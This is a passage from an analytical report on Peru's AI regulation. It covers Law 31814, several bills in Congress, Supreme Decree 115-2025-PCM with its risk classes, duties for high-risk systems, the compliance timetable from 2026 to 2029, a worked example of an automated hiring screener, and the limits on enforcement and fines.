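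The most demanding general proposal was Bill 7033/2023-CR. According to the Congreso de la República, Carlos Zeballos presented it to the Science committee, which he chaired, as a way to protect fundamental rights, privacy and security. ComexPerú (2024) described its main provisions in a letter of 4 April 2024. Developers would have to enter their AI systems in a public register and have them certified before launch. They and their suppliers would be liable for harm caused by the systems' decisions, and developers, suppliers and users would need insurance. The authorities could demand source code, and the secretariat could inspect systems, handle complaints and ban products.

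Zeballos evidently thought promotion was not enough. ComexPerú replied that Congress had already chosen promotion in Law 31814, and that any further rules belonged in the regulation, which the secretariat was then drafting. The association wanted the state to regulate conduct rather than technologies. It argued that registration and certification would delay new products, the insurance would burden small firms and open-source projects, and access to source code would endanger trade secrets.

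Much of this was reasonable. As ComexPerú described the bill, registration and certification applied to AI systems in general, so a harmless program would face the same requirements as one that screens job applicants. That is hard to reconcile with the risk-based approach in Law 31814. ComexPerú's appeal to net neutrality, which normally stops internet providers from favouring or blocking particular services, was less convincing because it has little to do with safety checks on a product. The association was also too quick to treat the principles in Law 31814 as existing protection, because they require nothing specific of companies.

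In June 2024, the Science committee circulated a new fourteen-article draft and asked the science council, CONCYTEC, for comments. Accinelli Obando (2024), a deputy director at the council, endorsed a report by David Luján, the specialist who had reviewed Cueto's bill two years earlier. Luján considered the draft redundant with Law 31814 and the law on the national science system, and therefore not viable. A CONCYTEC lawyer added that the committee had not made clear whether it meant to amend or repeal Law 31814.

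The lawyer was right that the definitions overlapped, but "redundant" was too harsh, because the draft would also have banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the indiscriminate collection of face images to build recognition databases. Law 31814 contains neither ban. CELE noted in 2026 that Peru's rules still do not expressly prohibit either practice, even with the regulation in place.

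That same June, Flavio Cruz introduced Bill 8223/2023-CR, *Ley de fomento y regulación del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Cruz Mamani, 2024), whose 27 articles distinguished AI systems by risk. High-risk uses would include biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, and whoever used such a system would have to assess and manage its risks. The bill would have banned subliminal manipulation and harmful social scoring. People would have to be told in advance that a system was in use and receive an explanation of how it reached its results. The secretariat would audit systems and could punish violations with fines or suspensions.

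Cruz's proposal would have supplied most of what Law 31814 lacks, but he prepared it carelessly. He wrote that Peru's government had no legal framework, just over a year after Congress had passed one, and the proposal's articles never mention Law 31814. Its principle of responsibility repeats the text of its principle of transparency. Some of his reasons for a new law, such as risk-based security standards and digital talent, were already in Law 31814.

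Elizabeth Medina proposed amending Law 31814 instead. Her bill, dated 10 November 2025, two months after the government published the regulation, would have added four principles: non-discrimination, transparency, due process for people affected by automated decisions, and responsibility for harm to consumers. It would also have required providers to register high-risk systems before putting them on the market. Unlike the register in Zeballos's bill, hers covered only systems that could do serious harm.

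Medina's most useful proposal was an article defining whom the law covers, which she pointed out Congress had never specified. It would have named private companies that develop, supply or use AI in Peru, including foreign firms that sell there. She overstated the gap in the regulation, which does cover private organisations, but a regulation is a weaker basis than a statute for imposing duties on them. Mejía expected companies to argue, once the duties began to apply, that the law did not authorise those duties. Medina's proposed article would have largely answered that argument.

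Her comparison with other countries was less reliable because she wrote that Brazil had approved its legal framework for AI in 2024, although only the Senate had passed it.

None of the three bills appears to have become law. In June 2026, CELE still described Peru's general framework as Law 31814 and its regulation. Mejía counted nine Peruvian laws centred on AI by July, the most in the region, and close to fifty bills in Congress. Legislators had agreed on narrow subjects such as crimes and consulates, but not on general duties for the companies and public bodies that use AI.

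The executive also resisted small changes. In December 2025, Katy Ugarte proposed adding a few adjectives to Article 4. In an opinion that Falconi Galvez (2026) sent to Congress for the prime minister's office, the secretariat objected that her amendment was "merely declarative" and created no specific mandate or legal consequences. The criticism was fair, but it applies equally to most of Law 31814.

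## From the law to binding rules, 2023 to 2026

The regulation was due around mid-November 2023, but the government did not publish a draft until May 2024. A second draft followed that November. The final text, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, appeared in the official gazette on 9 September 2025.

### Two drafts and a long delay

Anaís Zavala, a regulatory specialist at the digital secretariat, explained how the rules were drafted to Congress's Science committee on 28 April 2025 (transcript in Congreso de la República, *16.ª sesión ordinaria*, 2025). The first draft drew about a thousand contributions, she said, and the secretariat used them to write a second. The secretariat asked to skip the regulatory impact analysis, but the commission that reviews the quality of new rules refused because the second draft covered private organisations as well as public bodies. The secretariat then consulted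 again, in person and online, and received more than 2,300 contributions. Lawyers and engineers worked through them until about March 2025.

This explains much of the delay after May 2024, but not why the regulation had already missed its deadline by about six months when the first draft came out. Zavala gave no reason for that earlier delay. She expected the government to approve the final text in June 2025, but approval took longer.

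Covering companies made the regulation more useful, but it meant the secretariat could no longer use its shortcut. Zavala acknowledged that the law did not expressly define its scope, but argued that the state could not protect human rights in only one sector. That is a good policy reason for including companies, though it does not settle whether Congress had authorised the executive to do so.

The May 2024 draft contained principles missing from the law. *Informe nro 00102 dprc 2024* (2024), by the telecoms regulator OSIPTEL, lists eleven, including transparency, accountability and human oversight. The draft also left it to the data protection authority to punish data protection breaches, according to PRCP's *Se publica proyecto de reglamento de la ley* (2024). The final text kept both features.

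Zavala said the biggest change after the November draft was a new emphasis on promotion, innovation and financing. The secretariat added codes of conduct and impact assessments that companies could adopt voluntarily in return for official recognition. She said it had accepted more than 60% of the second round of contributions, but that figure includes those it accepted only in part.

### Three classes of risk

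In the regulation, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (PCM) applied the law's risk principle by sorting uses of AI into three classes. It banned "improper" uses, allowed high-risk uses under certain conditions, and treated all other uses as an acceptable risk. The class depends on what a system is used for, so the same face-matching software can be lawful for confirming a customer's identity but illegal for sorting passers-by into categories.

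The regulation bans the use of AI for:

- manipulating people's decisions by deception, subliminal techniques or the exploitation of their vulnerabilities
- autonomous lethal force in civilian settings
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights
- inferring traits such as ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, or scoring people in ways that lead to discrimination
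- identifying people biometrically in real time in public places in order to categorise them
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personal profile or personality traits

The ban on real-time biometric identification has a wide exception for preliminary criminal investigations, covering murder and kidnapping but also illegal mining and offences against the public administration. CELE objects that the exception does not require a judge's approval, and that the authorities could use it to identify people at a protest if some of them were under investigation. The EU's AI Act also has exceptions, but CELE considers Peru's broader.

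CELE also worries that any law authorising mass surveillance would be enough to make it legal. The regulation partly addresses this by banning disproportionate surveillance even when there is a legal basis, but it does not require anyone to assess proportionality before the surveillance starts. CELE's complaint about manipulation is harder to answer. The regulation does not distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, so targeted political advertising could count as either. CELE concedes that the EU's definition has a similar problem.

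High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring (except for fraud detection), medical diagnosis, assessing schoolchildren, deciding who receives social benefits, and managing critical infrastructure. Reading emotions at work or school is also high-risk, whereas the EU bans it. A general clause adds other uses that threaten fundamental rights and are either likely to discriminate or hard for people to supervise. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-risk can ask the secretariat.

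### What high-risk systems require

The main duties apply to developers, who design, program or train a system, and to "implementers", who put it to use. For a high-risk system, they must tell users in advance its purpose, its main functions and the kinds of decisions it can make. If its decisions affect human rights, they must also explain the results in accessible language to the people affected, including the main criteria and factors.

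Companies must keep an up-to-date record of how a high-risk system works, its data sources, the logic of its algorithm and its expected social and ethical effects. Trained staff must be able to stop, correct or override the system when it is used for important decisions in certain fields. Companies must also have internal policies on AI and teach their staff about its risks, even if their systems are not high-risk.

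Public bodies must also assess the impact of a high-risk system before developing or introducing it, carry out security audits before and during its operation, and publish the source code of AI systems paid for with public money. The impact assessment is voluntary for companies.

Several commentators missed this difference. *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Osterling, lists impact assessment among the private sector's obligations. *IA en el Perú* (León Pacheco, 2025), a report for Hiperderecho, also treats it as a duty for both sectors. The lack of this duty for the private sector is a significant gap, because an assessment could catch a biased system before it harms anyone.

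The regulation's definitions of developer and implementer expressly include public bodies, and its timetable sets dates for them to comply with the transparency article. CELE is therefore wrong to argue that the state has no comparable transparency duties.

Public bodies may not be able to do all this. The PCM told them to pay for it from existing budgets. The regulation relies on each institution's data governance officer to help keep biased data out of AI systems, but only 11% of ministries had such an officer in 2025, according to survey results cited by León Pacheco. She also cites an official draft strategy that rated the state's average maturity in managing data at 1.88 on a scale of 1 to 5.

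The regulation exempts personal use of AI. It also exempts AI used for national defence and security, provided the systems respect principles such as non-discrimination, proportionality and human oversight. There is no special procedure for checking that they do.

The secretariat gained the power to approve guidelines and issue binding opinions on what the AI rules mean. Those opinions could matter a great deal because so many of the categories are vague. The secretariat can also demand information and send technical alerts, but it still cannot order a company to switch off a system.

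### When the duties begin

Osterling dates the regulation's entry into force to 22 January 2026, 90 working days after publication. But the PCM brought the timetable for complying with the main duties into force on 10 September 2025, the day after publication, and counted every period from then. The first group's deadline therefore fell less than eight months after the regulation took effect.

| Deadline | Public sector | Private sector |
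|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | Executive, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | AI uses in health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance |
| 10 September 2027 | Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities and state companies | AI uses in transport, commerce and labour; small companies |
| 10 September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | AI uses in production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
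| 10 September 2029 | None | All other AI uses |
| Optional | Municipalities of types D to G | None |

These dates apply only to the transparency article and the chapters on the specific duties of public bodies and companies. The bans, the general principles and the secretariat's supervisory powers took effect in January 2026 for everyone the regulation covers.

Two days before the first deadline, Montezuma (2026) wrote in *Tablero digital 2026*, a column in the business newspaper *Gestión*, that it applied to five key sectors. It also applied to much of the state, including the courts, which had recently introduced an AI assistant called Curia. Zavala told Congress that Curia would speed up cases and make decisions more predictable.

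Under the timetable, a small lender has a year longer than a large bank to comply. But a small company in a field not named in the timetable, such as tourism, would have to comply in 2027, two years before its large competitors. The PCM probably meant to give small companies more time, so this looks like a drafting error.

### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a large retailer uses software to score job applications and automatically reject the lowest-scoring ones. In August 2023, the retailer had no specific duties to applicants under Law 31814, such as telling them about the software, explaining a rejection or keeping a record of how the scoring worked. It still had to follow other laws, including data protection law.

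The retailer's software is high-risk under the regulation because the list includes systems that "determine" the selection, evaluation or hiring of applicants. A company could argue that its software does not determine anything if its recruiters read every application and used the score only as a suggestion, but that argument would be hard to make for a company that rejects people automatically.

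The retailer will have to tell applicants in advance what the software does and what kinds of decisions it can make. It will have to keep the required record, adopt internal policies and train its staff. It will also have to explain a rejection if the decision affected the applicant's human rights, for instance through discrimination. Someone whose application the software scores probably counts as a "user" entitled to an explanation, because the regulation's definition includes people who interact with a system passively.

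The rules on human oversight are less clear. The specific duty to let trained staff override a system covers decisions in health, education, justice, finance, and access to programmes and basic services, but not employment. The retailer is still subject to a general principle that people must supervise AI systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*, AI in hiring requires human oversight. That is sensible advice, but the duty is weaker than the summary suggests.

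None of the specific duties applies to the retailer until 10 September 2027, because commerce and labour are both in the second group. The deadline for a bank using the same software is less clear, because the timetable refers to uses of AI "in the sectors" of finance and labour, and a bank hiring staff could belong to either. The bank would be safer assuming that its deadline passed in September 2026.

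The ban on discriminatory scoring already applies, regardless of these deadlines. It covers any evaluation of people that contributes to discriminatory results and violates fundamental rights, whatever data the system uses. If the retailer's software systematically rejected women, the retailer could be making a prohibited use of it, not just managing a high-risk use poorly. It therefore has good reason to test the software now, even though the formal impact assessment is voluntary.

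### Can companies be fined?

In August 2026, *Gestión* published Aynosa (2026), a column on AI fines, in *IA y regulación en Perú*. According to the picture caption, companies could face fines and the suspension of their AI operations, with an immediate stop if there was a risk of irreversible harm.

Neither Law 31814 nor the regulation provides for fines or such a suspension. The PCM could not have added them to the regulation, because a supreme decree does not have the force of law, and in Peru only a law or a measure with that force can give an agency the power to punish.

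The regulation relies instead on penalties in other laws, such as the data protection law. The secretariat must refer possible violations of intellectual property, fundamental rights or other legislation to the responsible authority. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can complain to the consumer and competition agency Indecopi, the police cybercrime division or the data protection authority, among others. The law firm PRCP's 2025 memo, *Se publica el reglamento de la ley*, explains that these authorities may open sanction proceedings after a referral. Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025) also lists the telecoms regulator as an enforcer.

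A company can therefore be fined if its use of AI also breaks a law that one of these agencies enforces. The retailer, for example, could face a penalty for misusing applicants' personal data. If it only failed to keep a record of how its algorithm worked, it is hard to see which agency could fine it, or how much. Companies do face a financial risk, as the press warning says, but the AI rules don't have their own scale of fines.

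An amendment proposed in Falconi Galvez's submission to Congress would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under each sector's rules. This would tie the law more closely to other agencies' penalties but would not create separate fines for AI.

### The dispute over Indecopi

Indecopi receives complaints about AI and also uses it. Its 2026 inspection plan included AI tools to support inspections and online monitoring, particularly of e-commerce, according to Osterling's *Boletin Defensa del Consumidor Febrero 2026* (2026).

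In July 2026 a report from the PCM reopened a debate about whether public bodies may use AI in proceedings that can end in a penalty. In the *Gestión* article *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores*, Rosales Diaz (2026) reported that specialists disagreed on whether existing law allowed Indecopi to use AI this way. The agency had already used AI in some investigations. The debate concerned due process and the principle of legality, under which a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do.

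Law 31814 gives Indecopi little legal basis for using AI in sanction cases, because the law's declaration of national interest grants no powers. The regulation sets conditions for public bodies that use AI but does not expressly authorise them to use it in such cases.

The answer should probably depend on what the software does. If it scans online shops for suspicious offers, Indecopi can plausibly say it is using a new tool to exercise its existing inspection powers. If the software weighs the evidence or proposes a fine, that argument is harder to make, because a company needs to understand the reasons for a penalty in order to challenge it.

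Software of the second kind might also count as high-risk under the regulation's general clause. Indecopi would then have to assess the software's impact, let staff override it where the oversight duty applies, and explain results that affected human rights. Those duties took effect for executive agencies only on 10 September 2026, about eight weeks after the article appeared.

### The strategy, the reports and a request for new powers

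Unlike the law, the regulation required the government to adopt a National AI Strategy, and it gave the PCM until 10 September 2026 to approve one. The PCM approved the strategy for 2026 to 2030 in April 2026, by Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM.

The secretariat had 180 working days, until around the beginning of June 2026, to approve the ethical guidelines, but Gutiérrez and Hurtado found that they were still pending in August. By then, companies in the first five sectors were about a month from their own deadline.

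The regulation also made the annual report to Congress more specific. The secretariat must now send it to the Science committee by the last working day of March and cover progress with AI services, the digital policy and the strategy. It is unclear whether the secretariat has delivered the reports that the law requires. Zavala's testimony to the committee in April 2025 covered some of the same topics, including an AI-assisted scanner at a hospital in Callao and an automated tax information service, and nobody had questions when the chair asked for them. But the committee had invited her to discuss the challenges of regulating AI, so her testimony is not evidence of a formal annual report.

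By September 2026 the executive had asked Congress for delegated powers to legislate on cybersecurity, digital governance, open finance and financial inclusion, according to Montezuma. That list does not mention AI, but the request could still affect it. Decrees issued under delegated powers have the force of law, so if Congress agreed and "digital governance" included AI, the government could use them to create the penalties it could not put in the regulation.
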